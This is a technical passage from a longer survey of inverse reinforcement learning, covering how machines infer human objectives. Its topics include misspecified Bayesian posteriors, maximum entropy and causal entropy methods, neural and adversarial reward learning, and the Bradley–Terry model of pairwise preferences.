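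The proof relies on the formula for the value of a policy from the previous section, V = (I − γP)⁻¹R, where P now holds the transition probabilities under whichever policy is being evaluated. For a fixed policy, the matrix doesn't depend on the reward, so value is linear in R. Taking expectations over the posterior gives

E[V] = (I − γP)⁻¹ E[R].

The expected value of any policy is therefore its value under the mean reward, and whichever policy is best for the mean reward is best in expectation. For example, if the sentry's reward for post B is equally likely to be 3 or −1, the machine can plan as though it were 1. (A machine that can collect more evidence before it commits may have better options.)

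Choi and Kim object that the best policy for the posterior mean reward can contradict the demonstrations. They consider five states in a row, with a reward of 1 at the right end, 0.1 at the left end and 0 between. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other jumps to the left end. The expert always tries to move right. Even with a prior centred on the true rewards, the best policy for the posterior mean jumps left in the leftmost state, because the mean averages over many reward functions that don't fit the expert's behaviour. The most probable reward function gives the expert's policy. In their tests on grids, with the true prior, using the most probable reward function lost less value than using the mean in all four settings where both methods ran.

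This doesn't refute the theorem, because if the posterior correctly describes the uncertainty, the mean gives the best policy on average, even where that policy departs from the demonstrations. Someone sure that the expert never makes mistakes should raise β, which removes the inconsistent rewards from the posterior. Both sides assume that the posterior covers the right set of candidates.

### How people infer goals

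*Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007) begins with a woman who walks down a street, pauses, then turns and runs the other way. She may be erratic, may have changed her mind, or may have finished one errand and be on her way to the next. The paper proposes that people reach such explanations by *inverse planning*, in which the observer has a mental model of how goals produce actions and uses Bayes' rule to reason backwards from the actions to the goal.

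Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned three explanations of an agent's path into three models, each with a different hypothesis space. In the simplest, the agent has one fixed goal, and any detour is noise. The second allows the goal to change along the way. The third allows a subgoal, a place the agent intends to pass through first. All three use the Boltzmann rule, with a penalty for every move until the agent arrives. Three experiments compared people's judgements with the predictions of these models and of a simple heuristic based only on the latest move.

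In the first experiment, 16 people watched animations of a dot moving around a small maze towards one of three marked goals, A, B and C. A cover story described the dots as intelligent aliens. Each animation stopped partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. In the second, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw up to four complete paths and predicted which of two routes the alien would take from a new starting place. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average ratings.

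| Model | Judging the goal partway | Judging it in retrospect | Predicting a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goals | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoals | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The heuristic does well because most paths are easy to read, so the hard cases are more informative. In some mazes the wall had a gap that offered a short cut to B. When an alien went around the wall instead, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even while its latest moves fit both goals equally well. They were reasoning about what the alien would have done if it had wanted B, which the heuristic doesn't account for. If the alien then turned towards B, people quickly switched to B, but the fixed-goal model still rated A more likely because it gave the earlier moves too much weight.

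In the third experiment, people inferred a subgoal when the alien made a large detour through the same square from several starting points. The model with changing goals treated these detours as changes of goal, so it predicted further arbitrary changes.

These fits are impressive, but they measure only how well the model matches people's judgments, since the aliens had no real goals against which to check those judgments. In the first two experiments, participants also had help narrowing down the possible goals, because the instructions told them that the aliens were heading for goals and the screen marked where those goals were.

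The fixed-goal model also shows how behavior can look noisy when a model lacks the right hypothesis. In the first experiment, it fitted people's ratings best with β at 0.5, compared with 2.0 for the model with changing goals. Baker and colleagues explain that the fixed-goal model could account for a detour only as poor planning by the alien.

### Why the posterior always adds up to one

The robot in the cup example is missing a hypothesis too. To see what Bayesian inference does about it, write the candidates as h and expand the denominator of Bayes' rule:

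P(h | D) = P(D | h) P(h) / Σ P(D | h′) P(h′), summing over every candidate h′ in the hypothesis space.

The denominator is the sum of all the possible numerators, so the posterior probabilities add up to one whatever the data. If every candidate had explained the data a million times worse, the numerator and denominator would both be a million times smaller and the posterior would be exactly the same. For any two candidates, the denominator cancels:

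P(h₁ | D) / P(h₂ | D) = [P(D | h₁) / P(D | h₂)] × [P(h₁) / P(h₂)].

The posterior depends on how well the candidates fit relative to each other and doesn't show how well any of them fits in absolute terms.

In the cup example, the person cares only about closeness and always takes path 3, but the robot considers only "height" and "laptop". Path 3 has a laptop time of 2, against 3 for path 1 and 0 for path 2. With β = 1, its probability under "laptop" is

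exp(−2) / [exp(−3) + exp(0) + exp(−2)] = 0.1353 / 1.1851 = 0.1142.

Its height is 3, against 0 for path 1 and 3 for path 2, so its probability under "height" is

exp(−3) / [exp(0) + exp(−3) + exp(−3)] = 0.0498 / 1.0996 = 0.0453.

Path 3 is unlikely under both candidates. If the robot starts by giving them equal probability, one demonstration of path 3 raises the probability of "laptop" to 0.1142 / (0.1142 + 0.0453), or 71.6 percent. Each such demonstration multiplies the odds in favour of "laptop" by 2.52. The last column compares "laptop" with choosing among the three paths at random, which gives path 3 a probability of one third.

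| Demonstrations of path 3 | Posterior for "laptop" | Posterior for "height" | How many times better a random chooser explains the data than "laptop" does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.6% | 28.4% | 2.9 |
| 2 | 86.4% | 13.6% | 8.5 |
| 5 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 212 |
| 10 | 99.99% | 0.01% | 45,000 |

After five demonstrations, the robot assigns a 99 percent probability to the person wanting to keep the cup away from the laptop, though the same five trips would be about 212 times more likely if the person had chosen paths at random. The laptop objective gets such a high probability only because path 3 spends slightly less time near the laptop than path 1 does, while no path is higher.

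A robot that acted on this posterior would serve the person badly. After one demonstration, the average costs of the three paths are 2.15, 0.85 and 2.28. Ramachandran and Amir's theorem implies that the robot should take path 2, which has the lowest average cost but is as close to the person as a path can get. Path 3, which the person chose, has the highest average cost.

If the robot had also considered "closeness", that candidate's probability would have reached 85 percent after one demonstration and over 99.99 percent after five. But leaving it out amounts to giving it a prior probability of zero. Because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, the probability stays at zero no matter how many demonstrations the robot sees.

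### What unlimited data does

More data makes the robot more certain, and statisticians have known for decades what it becomes certain of. The answer uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how badly a candidate predicts the choices that people really make. If P₀(x) is the true probability of choice x, the divergence of candidate h is

KL(h) = Σ P₀(x) log [P₀(x) / P(x | h)], summing over the possible choices.

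KL(h) is zero if h gives every choice its true probability, and positive otherwise. If the person makes n independent choices, the log likelihood ratio of candidate h₁ to candidate h₂ is a sum of n terms, one per choice. By the law of large numbers, the average term approaches KL(h₂) − KL(h₁). The log odds for the candidate with the smaller KL therefore grow roughly in proportion to n, and eventually outweigh any prior that gives both candidates some probability.

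For the cup, P₀ is 1 for path 3 and 0 for the others, so the divergence is −log P(path 3 | h). It is 2.17 for "laptop" and 3.09 for "height". The difference is the logarithm of 2.52, the factor by which each demonstration multiplied the odds.

*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) proves a general result of this kind. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives a version for finite lists of candidates, in which the posterior concentrates on the candidate with the smallest divergence if all the divergences are finite, one candidate is strictly closest, and the prior gives every candidate some probability. For candidates that vary smoothly, such as feature weights, *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) proves that the posterior approaches a bell curve that narrows around the closest one. For richer spaces,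 *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which the usual condition on the prior is not enough to guarantee concentration.

When two candidates tie for closest to the truth, the posterior may never converge. Berk gave an example of this, and *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes a simple case. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only candidates are that it lands heads 20 percent of the time and that it lands heads 80 percent of the time. Each head multiplies the odds for the second by 4 and each tail divides them by 4, so a small surplus of heads or tails strongly favors one candidate. After 100 tosses, there is about a 76 percent chance that the posterior assigns more than 99 percent probability to one of them. With more tosses, it can come to favor the other just as strongly,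 and *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) notes that it may alternate forever.

### Why a wide posterior is no safeguard

In the cup and coin examples, the posterior is narrow but wrong, so tracking uncertainty does not reveal the machine's mistake. A machine that acted whenever its posterior was narrow, and was careful only when it was wide, would act on the wrong objective here.

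A posterior that stays wide is not much safer, because its width reflects only differences between the candidate objectives. "Height" and "laptop" differ on path 1, but path 2 is at least as good as path 3 under both, so uncertainty about which objective is correct can't give the robot a reason to prefer path 3. Methods that guard against bad outcomes have the same limitation. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, for example, allows the machine to optimise for the worst part of its posterior instead of the average. That helps if the true objective is among the unlikely candidates, but not if it was left out of them.

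The width of the distribution can be wrong even as a measure of uncertainty about the closest candidate. Kleijn and van der Vaart consider an analyst who estimates an average from data and assumes a standard deviation of 1. If the true standard deviation is 3, the range to which the analyst gives 95 percent probability will contain the true average only about 49 percent of the time. If the true standard deviation is below 1, the range is wider than necessary. The closest candidate in this example has the right average, so the analyst's estimate converges on the correct answer, but the analyst misjudges how close it is.

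Some decision theorists therefore treat the concern that every candidate is wrong separately from uncertainty about which one is right. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) has the decision-maker consider every distribution within a chosen Kullback–Leibler distance, ε, of a candidate, including distributions outside the model. Choosing ε is difficult. In the cup example, ε must be at least 2.17 for the distributions around "laptop" to include the actual person's, and at that distance the robot must also allow for somebody who always takes path 2.

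### When the closest candidate is good enough

The usual defence is that every model is wrong and the closest available approximation is often good enough. This is reasonable, and much of applied statistics depends on it. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* accepts that models are always false, but says the effect on the quantities a scientist cares about can range from non-existent to profound. Whether the defence works for an inferred objective depends on several conditions.

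The closest candidate is guaranteed to predict well only if its divergence from the true distribution is small, not just smaller than the other candidates'. By Pinsker's inequality, if the divergence is d, in natural logarithms, the candidate's probability for any event is within √(d/2) of the true one. A divergence of 0.02 therefore guarantees that the candidate's probabilities are within 10 percentage points of the true ones. For "laptop", the divergence is 2.17 and the bound is above 1, so it guarantees nothing.

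The machine also has to use the objective in situations like those it learned from. If the laptop always sits beside the person, "laptop" will predict the person's choices well until somebody moves the laptop to another room. The divergence only measures predictions about the choices in the data, so a small value doesn't rule out this failure.

A model can predict a person's choices well and still give a poor estimate of what the person wants, because the same choices can result from different combinations of objective and behavioural model. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of human behaviour. They also show that, without those assumptions, some small biases in the behavioural model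 can make the error in the reward arbitrarily large.

Road navigation plausibly meets the first two conditions, because the system can check its predictions against millions of new trips on the same roads. A household robot that has seen five demonstrations and then has to work in a rearranged kitchen probably doesn't meet them.

### Using the discarded constant

Bayesian inference defines a measure of absolute fit, P(D), which is the denominator that PolicyWalk cancels. If a sampler of this kind ran on the two cup candidates after five demonstrations, it would always accept a move from "height" to "laptop" and would accept the reverse move about once in 102 attempts. It would spend 99 percent of its time on "laptop" without ever calculating P(D), which is about 0.00001.

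P(D) is hard to interpret by itself, because any long record of behaviour is improbable in detail. It is more useful for comparing models, and statisticians call it the *marginal likelihood* when they use it this way. A model of a person who chooses at random assigns the five demonstrations a probability of (1/3)⁵, or 0.0041, which is about 420 times P(D) for the robot's whole hypothesis space. A designer who saw this comparison would know that something was wrong, but not what. The space might lack the right objective, or β might be too high for a person who chooses carelessly.

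Baker and colleagues made this comparison between their four models of the aliens' goals. Figures closer to zero are better:

| Log marginal likelihood | Judging the goal partway | Judging it in retrospect | Predicting a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | −773.6 | −1118.5 | −457.2 |
| Changing goals | −641.9 | −832.4 | −294.3 |
| Subgoals | −651.6 | −860.1 | −236.5 |
| Latest move only | −778.5 | −1068.1 | −391.5 |

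In each experiment, the model that best explained the aliens' movements also best matched people's judgements. Baker and colleagues suggest that participants used what they had seen to choose both a kind of goal to consider and a particular goal. A person can stop assuming that an alien has one fixed destination and start considering errands, which the robot in the cup example can't do.

Like Bayes' rule, the comparison only ranks the candidates it is given, in this case models, and all of them may be poor. One remedy is to lengthen the list. Michini and How, in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the data determine how to divide a demonstration into parts, each with its own simple reward, instead of fitting one complicated reward to the whole demonstration. Baker and colleagues were working on adding models in which the moving thing has no goal, because it is an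 inanimate object or an animal moving without intention. An observer with such a model can reject every goal at once, but only in favour of an alternative on the list.

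## Maximum entropy methods and neural rewards, 2008 to 2026

Many different patterns of behaviour can match an expert's average features. If a driver's trips contain five miles of motorway on average, she may drive five miles of it every time, or alternate between none and ten. Abbeel and Ng had no rule for choosing between such possibilities. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) kept the matching requirement and added a rule for choosing. Most of the neural methods of the next decade build on that rule.

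### The least committed distribution

The rule comes from the physicist Edwin Jaynes, who proposed in 1957 that one should choose the probability distribution with the highest entropy among those consistent with what is known. Entropy, −Σ P log P, measures uncertainty. It is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. Choosing a consistent distribution with lower entropy would favour some paths without support from the data.

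Let ζ stand for a path, φ(ζ) for its feature totals, and φ̃ for the average feature totals in the demonstrations. If every action has only one possible result, the problem is to

maximise −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ), subject to Σ P(ζ)φ(ζ) = φ̃ and Σ P(ζ) = 1.

The standard technique multiplies each constraint by an unknown number, a Lagrange multiplier, and adds it to the quantity being maximised. Call the multipliers w for the features and λ for the total. Setting the derivative with respect to P(ζ) to zero gives

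−log P(ζ) − 1 + w · φ(ζ) + λ = 0,

which rearranges to

P(ζ) = exp(w · φ(ζ)) / Z(w), where Z(w) is the sum of exp(w · φ) over all paths.

This is the Boltzmann rule applied to whole paths with β = 1, and the multipliers w act as the reward weights. The exponential form, which Ramachandran and Amir had assumed, follows here from feature matching and maximum entropy.

The distribution gives the same probability to any two paths with the same feature totals. For the robot with the cup, a path that brushes past the person is as likely as one that keeps well away, if the heights and laptop times match. Treating these paths as equally likely assumes that the person is indifferent to everything that has no feature.

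### Fitting the weights

Maximising entropy under these constraints turns out to be equivalent to choosing the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The average log likelihood of a demonstration is

L(w) = w · φ̃ − log Z(w).

The derivative of log Z(w) is the average of the feature totals under the model, so the gradient of L is

φ̃ − Σ P(ζ)φ(ζ), or observed features minus expected features.

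If the demonstrations contain more motorway driving than the model predicts, the weight on motorway goes up. When L, the likelihood of the demonstrations, reaches its maximum, the predicted and demonstrated amounts match, so Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee also applies here. In a deterministic environment, L has no local maxima below the global one, so simple hill climbing works.

The difficulty is computing the expected features, because the number of possible paths grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing the paths by working through the states twice:

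1. Start at the destination and work backwards. For each state, add up exp(reward) over all the ways of continuing from there. An action's probability is its share of that sum.
2. Start where the trip began and work forwards, using these probabilities to find how often the model visits each state on average.
3. Multiply the visits by the features of each state to get the expected features.
4. Move the weights a small step in the direction of observed minus expected features. Go back to step 1 until the gap is small.

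### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues recorded the GPS positions of 25 Yellow Cab drivers for 12 weeks, covering over 100,000 miles. They modelled the road network as a decision problem with more than 300,000 road segments as states, and used 22 features to describe each segment's type, speed, number of lanes and turns. After discarding about 30 percent of the 13,000 trips as too short, too circular or too noisy, they trained the models on a fifth of the rest and tested them on the other 7,403. Each model had to predict a trip's route from its origin and destination.

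| Model | Average share of route distance predicted | Trips with at least 90% of distance predicted | Average log probability of the route taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% | – |
| Boltzmann rule for each action | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

The maximum entropy model's improvements over the other models are statistically significant but modest, and it still gets a large part of the route wrong on nearly half of the trips. The gain is clearer in the last column. If the logarithms are natural, the model assigns a typical route almost three times the probability that the action-by-action model does.

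Ziebart and colleagues attribute some of the difference to a fault in applying the Boltzmann rule to each action separately, as Ramachandran and Amir did. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B. One leaves A by its own road, while the other two share a road and split later. The action-by-action model gives each of the two roads out of A half the probability, so the first route gets 50 percent and the others 25 percent each. The maximum entropy model gives each route a third. The action-by-action model can also make a worse route more probable than the best one.

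The system can also use the probability of each route to guess where a driver is going. For each possible destination, it compares the total weight of all routes there from the driver's current position with the total weight of all routes there from the start of the trip, then applies Bayes' rule. In one example, a taxi heading west is very unlikely to be going to any of three destinations in the east. Baker and colleagues used a similar calculation to explain how people interpret the movements of a dot.

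All of these tests measure prediction. Nobody asked the drivers what they were trading off, so the results don't show whether the learned costs match the ones the drivers actually weighed.

### When the environment is random

The derivation assumed that each action has only one possible result. For random environments, the 2008 paper used an approximation that multiplied each path's weight by the probability of the chance events along it. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how this approximation can fail, using the example of a traveller who can take either a long, safe route to a goal worth 1 or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a disaster worth −100.

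Without discounting, the safe route gets a weight of e, the lucky shortcut ½e, and the unlucky shortcut ½e⁻¹⁰⁰, which is practically zero. The formula describes a traveller who takes the shortcut a third of the time and almost never has bad luck. No policy could produce that pattern, because half of all shortcut trips end in disaster.

The error also distorts the inferred objective. Suppose a careful traveller always takes the safe route. Both successful trips end at the same goal, so the lucky shortcut keeps half the weight of the safe route, however bad the disaster is. The only way to make the shortcut less probable is to reward the intermediate stop on the safe route. The inferred reward would then imply that the traveller likes the stop, when they were only avoiding a risk.

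Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, fixed this by accounting for what the person knows at each moment. Someone choosing an action now cannot know how later chance events will turn out. *Causal entropy* adds up the uncertainty in each action given only the state the person has reached:

H(A‖S) = H(A₀ | S₀) + H(A₁ | S₁) + H(A₂ | S₂) + …

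As *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains, this removes the bonus that ordinary entropy gives for randomness in the environment itself. Maximising it, with the same feature-matching constraint, leads to three equations (here with discounting):

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′)V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summed over the actions

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

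Ordinary planning sets V(s) to the largest Q-value, and the logarithm of the sum is a smoothed version of that maximum. The method now takes a plain average over chance outcomes. The shortcut is worth −49.5 and the safe route 1, so the probability of taking the shortcut falls to about 1 in 10²². Rust's bus-engine model uses the same equations, which he had derived by assuming private shocks. The 2008 and 2010 methods agree in a deterministic environment, and in both the gradient is observed minus expected features.

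Ziebart and colleagues tested the causal entropy method on a simulated helicopter. They took a controller that hovers optimally, added noise to its actions, and recorded five flights of 100 steps each. Maximum margin planning learned a poor controller from these flights, because no cost function made behaviour with those features optimal. The causal entropy method learned a controller that did at least as well as the demonstrations under the true cost, and often better. The true cost was quadratic, as the method assumed, so the experiment tested how the method handles noisy demonstrations when its assumed form of cost function is correct.

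Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020) gave the original model a cleaner justification in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They proved that, among the distributions over paths that match the features, the model selects the one closest to the environment's own dynamics in Kullback–Leibler divergence. They also found that the published algorithms only approximate the gradient in random environments, which Ziebart confirmed to them, and that an exact version learns better rewards. However, the closest distribution may still be one that no policy can produce, so the problem of the careful traveller remains.

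### Neural networks in place of weighted sums

The Pittsburgh model had 22 features, and the Google Maps model described by Rawat and Rust has 360 million parameters. In an early step between them, *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) replaced the weighted sum with a neural network that computes a state's reward from its features.

Training needs only one extra application of the chain rule. The derivative of the log likelihood with respect to a state's reward is the number of times the demonstrations visit that state minus the expected number of visits under the model. Backpropagation converts these differences into changes in the network's parameters. Gleave and Toyer point out that the maximum entropy justification holds only when the reward is a weighted sum, although the procedure still maximises likelihood and seems to work well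 in practice.

Wulfmeier and colleagues tested the network on grid worlds, using simulated experts who acted at random 30 percent of the time. In one world, every cell was red or blue. A cell's reward was positive if exactly four of the nine cells in its neighbourhood were blue, negative if exactly five were, and zero otherwise. No weighted sum of the nine colours can represent this rule. The network learned it accurately and did better than three alternatives, including the original linear method. It also did well on new, randomly generated maps.

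The network learned a reusable reward, but the nine colours in its input completely determined the true reward. When the researchers added irrelevant features to another grid world, the network overfitted slightly more than a method based on Gaussian processes, a smoother kind of function. They did not test the effect of removing a relevant feature.

### A cost function for a robot arm

Grid worlds are small enough for the backward and forward passes. A robot arm with seven joints is not, and its designer may not have a model of how it moves. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimated Z from samples instead. If the robot tries out paths from a known distribution q, then

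Z ≈ the average of exp(−cost(ζ)) / q(ζ) over the sampled paths.

Dividing by q corrects for the robot trying some paths more often than others. The estimate is good only if the samples include many low-cost paths, and nobody knows in advance which paths those are. The method therefore improves the cost function and the robot's policy together. The robot runs its current policy, and training lowers the cost of the demonstrations relative to the robot's own attempts. The policy then moves towards paths that now have a low cost, which provides better samples for the next round.

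A real robot learned two tasks this way, each from 25 to 30 demonstrations in which a person moved its arm by hand. In the first task, the robot placed a dish gently in a rack. With a cost function that the researchers wrote themselves, it had moved so aggressively that it cracked a plate. In the second, it poured almonds from one cup into another, which it located by camera.

| Task and type of cost function | Earlier sampling method | Policy learned together with the cost | New policy trained on the finished cost |
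|---|---|---|---|
| Dish, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, simple linear form | 0% | 0% | – |

The last column shows whether the learned cost function could be reused to train a new policy. It could for the dish task, but for pouring, the new policy succeeded only about a third of the time. Finn and colleagues describe such cost functions as explaining the demonstrations only locally, and suggest that one can keep the policy and discard the cost function. This is sensible if the goal is to pour almonds into a cup, but it gives up on inferring what the demonstrator wanted.

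The networks also needed two added assumptions to learn well. One penalised costs that change at an uneven rate along a path, and the other penalised costs that fail to fall steadily as a demonstration proceeds. The second suits tasks with a definite end, such as racking a dish, but would be a poor assumption about someone who cares how the task is done.

### Learning from a classifier

Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning (2016) trains a *discriminator*, a network that classifies each pair of state and action as coming from the expert or from the learner. The learner receives a reward when the discriminator mistakes its actions for the expert's. A perfectly trained discriminator outputs

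D(s, a) = expert's frequency of (s, a) / (expert's frequency + learner's frequency).

As the learner improves, the two frequencies converge. When they are equal, D is one half everywhere, so every action earns the same reward. The learner then has a good policy, but the final discriminator contains no information about the objective. Arbital's description of a learned reward as a classifier was a fair comment on Abbeel and Ng's algorithm and is literally true of this one.

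Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine designed adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (2018) to get a reward out of the same contest. They gave the discriminator a fixed form,

D(s, a) = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)),

where π is the learner's current policy and f is the part that training adjusts. When the learner matches the expert, D is again one half, but now exp(f) must equal π(a | s), so f is the logarithm of the expert's action probability. To separate the objective from this description of behaviour, they split f into a reward g(s) and a correction γh(s′) − h(s) for the difference in value between successive states. The reward g can be reused in a changed environment, but *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* notes that recovering it requires strong conditions, such as a true reward that depends only on the state and an environment without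 randomness.

Successful imitation is weak evidence that either kind of network has learned the objective. Gleave and Toyer discuss Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose run ends when it falls over. A constant positive reward for every step is enough to produce behaviour that looks competent. Some network designs force the learned reward to be positive at every step, so a method that uses one can succeed on such a task without having learned the objective. Gleave and Toyer recommend comparing methods on tasks of fixed length.

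### Replacing the contest with two standard steps

The adversarial methods train two networks against each other. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, from 2025, avoids this by starting from the observation that f ends up as log π(a | s). If that is the reward, then in the causal entropy equations V(s) = log Σ π(a | s) = log 1 = 0 in every state, and the predicted policy is exp(log π(a | s)) = π(a | s). So the logarithm of the person's action probabilities is a reward that fits their behavior perfectly, as long as every action has some chance of being chosen.

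An ordinary classifier can estimate those probabilities. To get beyond a restatement of behaviour, the analyst has to add a fact about the reward, for example that doing nothing is worth zero in every state. More generally, the analyst fixes the average reward in each state, g(s), under some reference policy μ. The method then has three steps:

1. Train a classifier to predict the person's action in each state, and take the logarithm of its probabilities.
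2. Use regression to find the Q-values of μ, treating log π(a | s) − g(s) as the reward.
3. Set the person's reward for each action to its Q-value, minus the average Q-value under μ in that state, plus g(s).

In experiments, this method recovered rewards more accurately than DeepPQR, an earlier neural method that depends on a single reference action, and it remained accurate as the number of actions grew. It produces a reusable reward, but only as trustworthy as the added fact. If doing nothing is tedious in some states and pleasant in others, the recovered reward may mispredict what the person would do in a changed environment. (For comparing policies in the original environment, the logarithm from step 1 is already enough.)

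A perfect fit always exists here, as it does in Ng and Russell's test when rewards can depend on the action, so the fit would be just as good for a person who was not pursuing any objective.

### Does a larger hypothesis space solve the problem?

The hypothesis space of older methods may not contain the right objective, and enlarging it with a neural network often helps. In an almond-pouring task, the linear cost never produced a successful pour. In another task, the reward was positive for exactly four blue cells, negative for exactly five and zero for any other number, which a weighted sum could not represent however much data was available. A neural network solved both problems.

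Maximum entropy does less well on the cup example, where the person cares only about closeness and always takes path 3. If the model can only penalize height and laptop time, the best fit sets both weights to zero, as maximum margin planning did. Path 3 then gets a probability of 33 percent, the same as under random choice, so a designer who checked the fit would see that the model doesn't explain the person's choices.

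Now let the weights take either sign, with positive meaning that the person likes the feature. With both weights at zero, the expected height is 2 and the expected laptop time 1.67. Both are below path 3's values of 3 and 2, so both weights rise. With a step size of 1, training goes as follows:

| Round | Weight on height | Weight on laptop time | Probability of path 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 33% |
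| 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 63% |
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.94 | 81% |
| 3 | 1.34 | 1.12 | 86% |

No finite weights are best, because larger weights keep moving the probability of path 3 closer to 100 percent. The learned objective is the same false one that the margin methods reached, a preference for height and for the laptop. Enlarging the space of candidates did not add the missing feature, but the learned objective now predicts every trip and easily beats the random chooser. The comparison that exposed the failure of the two-candidate version therefore no longer shows that anything is wrong.

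Defenders of large hypothesis spaces can reply, sometimes correctly, that three paths are far too few and that more varied situations would expose the error. If we add a fourth path with a height of 4, a laptop time of 4 and a closeness of 3, the weights from round 3 give the new path a probability of 97 percent, but the person still takes path 3. Retraining doesn't help much, because no weights, positive or negative, make path 3 the best of the four. The best fit gives path 3 a probability of 27 percent, barely above the 25 percent of random choice.

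However, a more flexible model, such as a neural network with the same two inputs, can fit the fourth path by assigning a high reward to a height of 3 with a laptop time of 2 and a low reward to the other combinations. The fit is then perfect again, but the network still has no information about closeness.

For every function of height and laptop time to fail, the situation has to change in a way that doesn't affect those inputs. Suppose the person moves to the other side of the table, so that path 1 now avoids them. The heights and laptop times stay the same, but the person switches from path 3 to path 1. If the robot sees both layouts equally often, no reward built from its two inputs can give the chosen paths an average probability above 50 percent. With only those inputs, the robot can't distinguish a perfectly consistent person from someone who chooses between paths 1 and 3 with equal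 probability.

Even then, training may not reveal a problem. Large positive weights, with the weight on laptop time three times the weight on height, can match the average features as closely as desired, and the result still beats a random chooser. A designer could detect the problem by checking whether the person's choice depends on the layout, but would have to look for that dependence.

The reply is strongest if the robot gets richer inputs as well as more varied data. A camera image shows where the person is sitting, so a network that used it could represent closeness to the person even if nobody had thought to include it. The almond experiment offers some support. Retraining the cost function and policy together for a new cup position worked far more often than reusing the old cost function, and Finn and colleagues suspect this is because the demonstrations covered only a small part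 of the possible variation. But the new data in that experiment came from the robot's own attempts, and the camera features already located the cup.

With richer inputs, more objectives also fit a given set of demonstrations. The same researchers tried to learn costs directly from image pixels and found the problem too underdetermined to solve. They had at most 30 demonstrations per task, and a system with millions would do better. But even millions would not distinguish the effect of closeness from those of height and laptop time if people always sat in the same chair, and a designer who hasn't thought of closeness has no particular reason to ask them to move.

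## Learning from comparisons and corrections, 1952 to 2026

A demonstration requires somebody who can do the task. Few people could steer a simulated robot through a backflip, but almost anyone can watch two attempts and pick the better one. People can also correct a robot's movement, for instance by pushing its arm. With both kinds of feedback, the machine influences what the person responds to, so it could in principle collect more varied evidence than a fixed set of demonstrations.

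### The Bradley–Terry model and Luce's rule

Most of these methods rely on a formula for ranking things in pairs, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If each option has a reward r, the probability that a person prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)] = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

The last expression is the logistic function of the difference, written σ(r_A − r_B). Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare the model to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts who will win. A gap of 400 Elo points means odds of 10 to 1, equivalent to a reward difference of 2.3.

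In 1959, the psychologist Duncan Luce gave a rule for predicting choices among any number of options, which is the Boltzmann rule in another notation. He derived it from an axiom that the odds of choosing A over B don't depend on what else is available. The axiom lets a machine learn from pairs and then predict choices from larger sets, but it isn't always plausible. Suppose a person is equally likely to take either of two paths, and somebody adds a third path that differs from the second by a millimetre. Luce's rule gives each path a probability of one third, but the person would presumably still take the first path about half the time.

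To fit the model, one chooses the rewards that maximise the log likelihood of the answers:

L = Σ log σ(r_winner − r_loser), summed over all comparisons.

The derivative of L with respect to an option's reward is the number of comparisons the option won minus the number the model predicts it would win. This derivative is zero at the best fit, so each option's predicted wins equal its actual wins. Maximum entropy methods match features in the same way.

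### What comparisons leave open

The formula contains only differences, so adding 100 to every reward does not change its predictions. This is harmless when the options are fixed, but it can matter when the machine controls how long a task lasts. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) give the example of a task with a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal. Adding 2 to the reward for every step makes it +1, and the best policy is then to avoid the goal forever. Both reward functions predict the same answers for any two clips of equal length, so no number of such comparisons can distinguish them.

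The scale of the rewards is also undetermined, since only reward multiplied by β affects the probabilities. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) treats the scale as arbitrary and resets it every 100,000 steps because reinforcement learning is very sensitive to reward scale.

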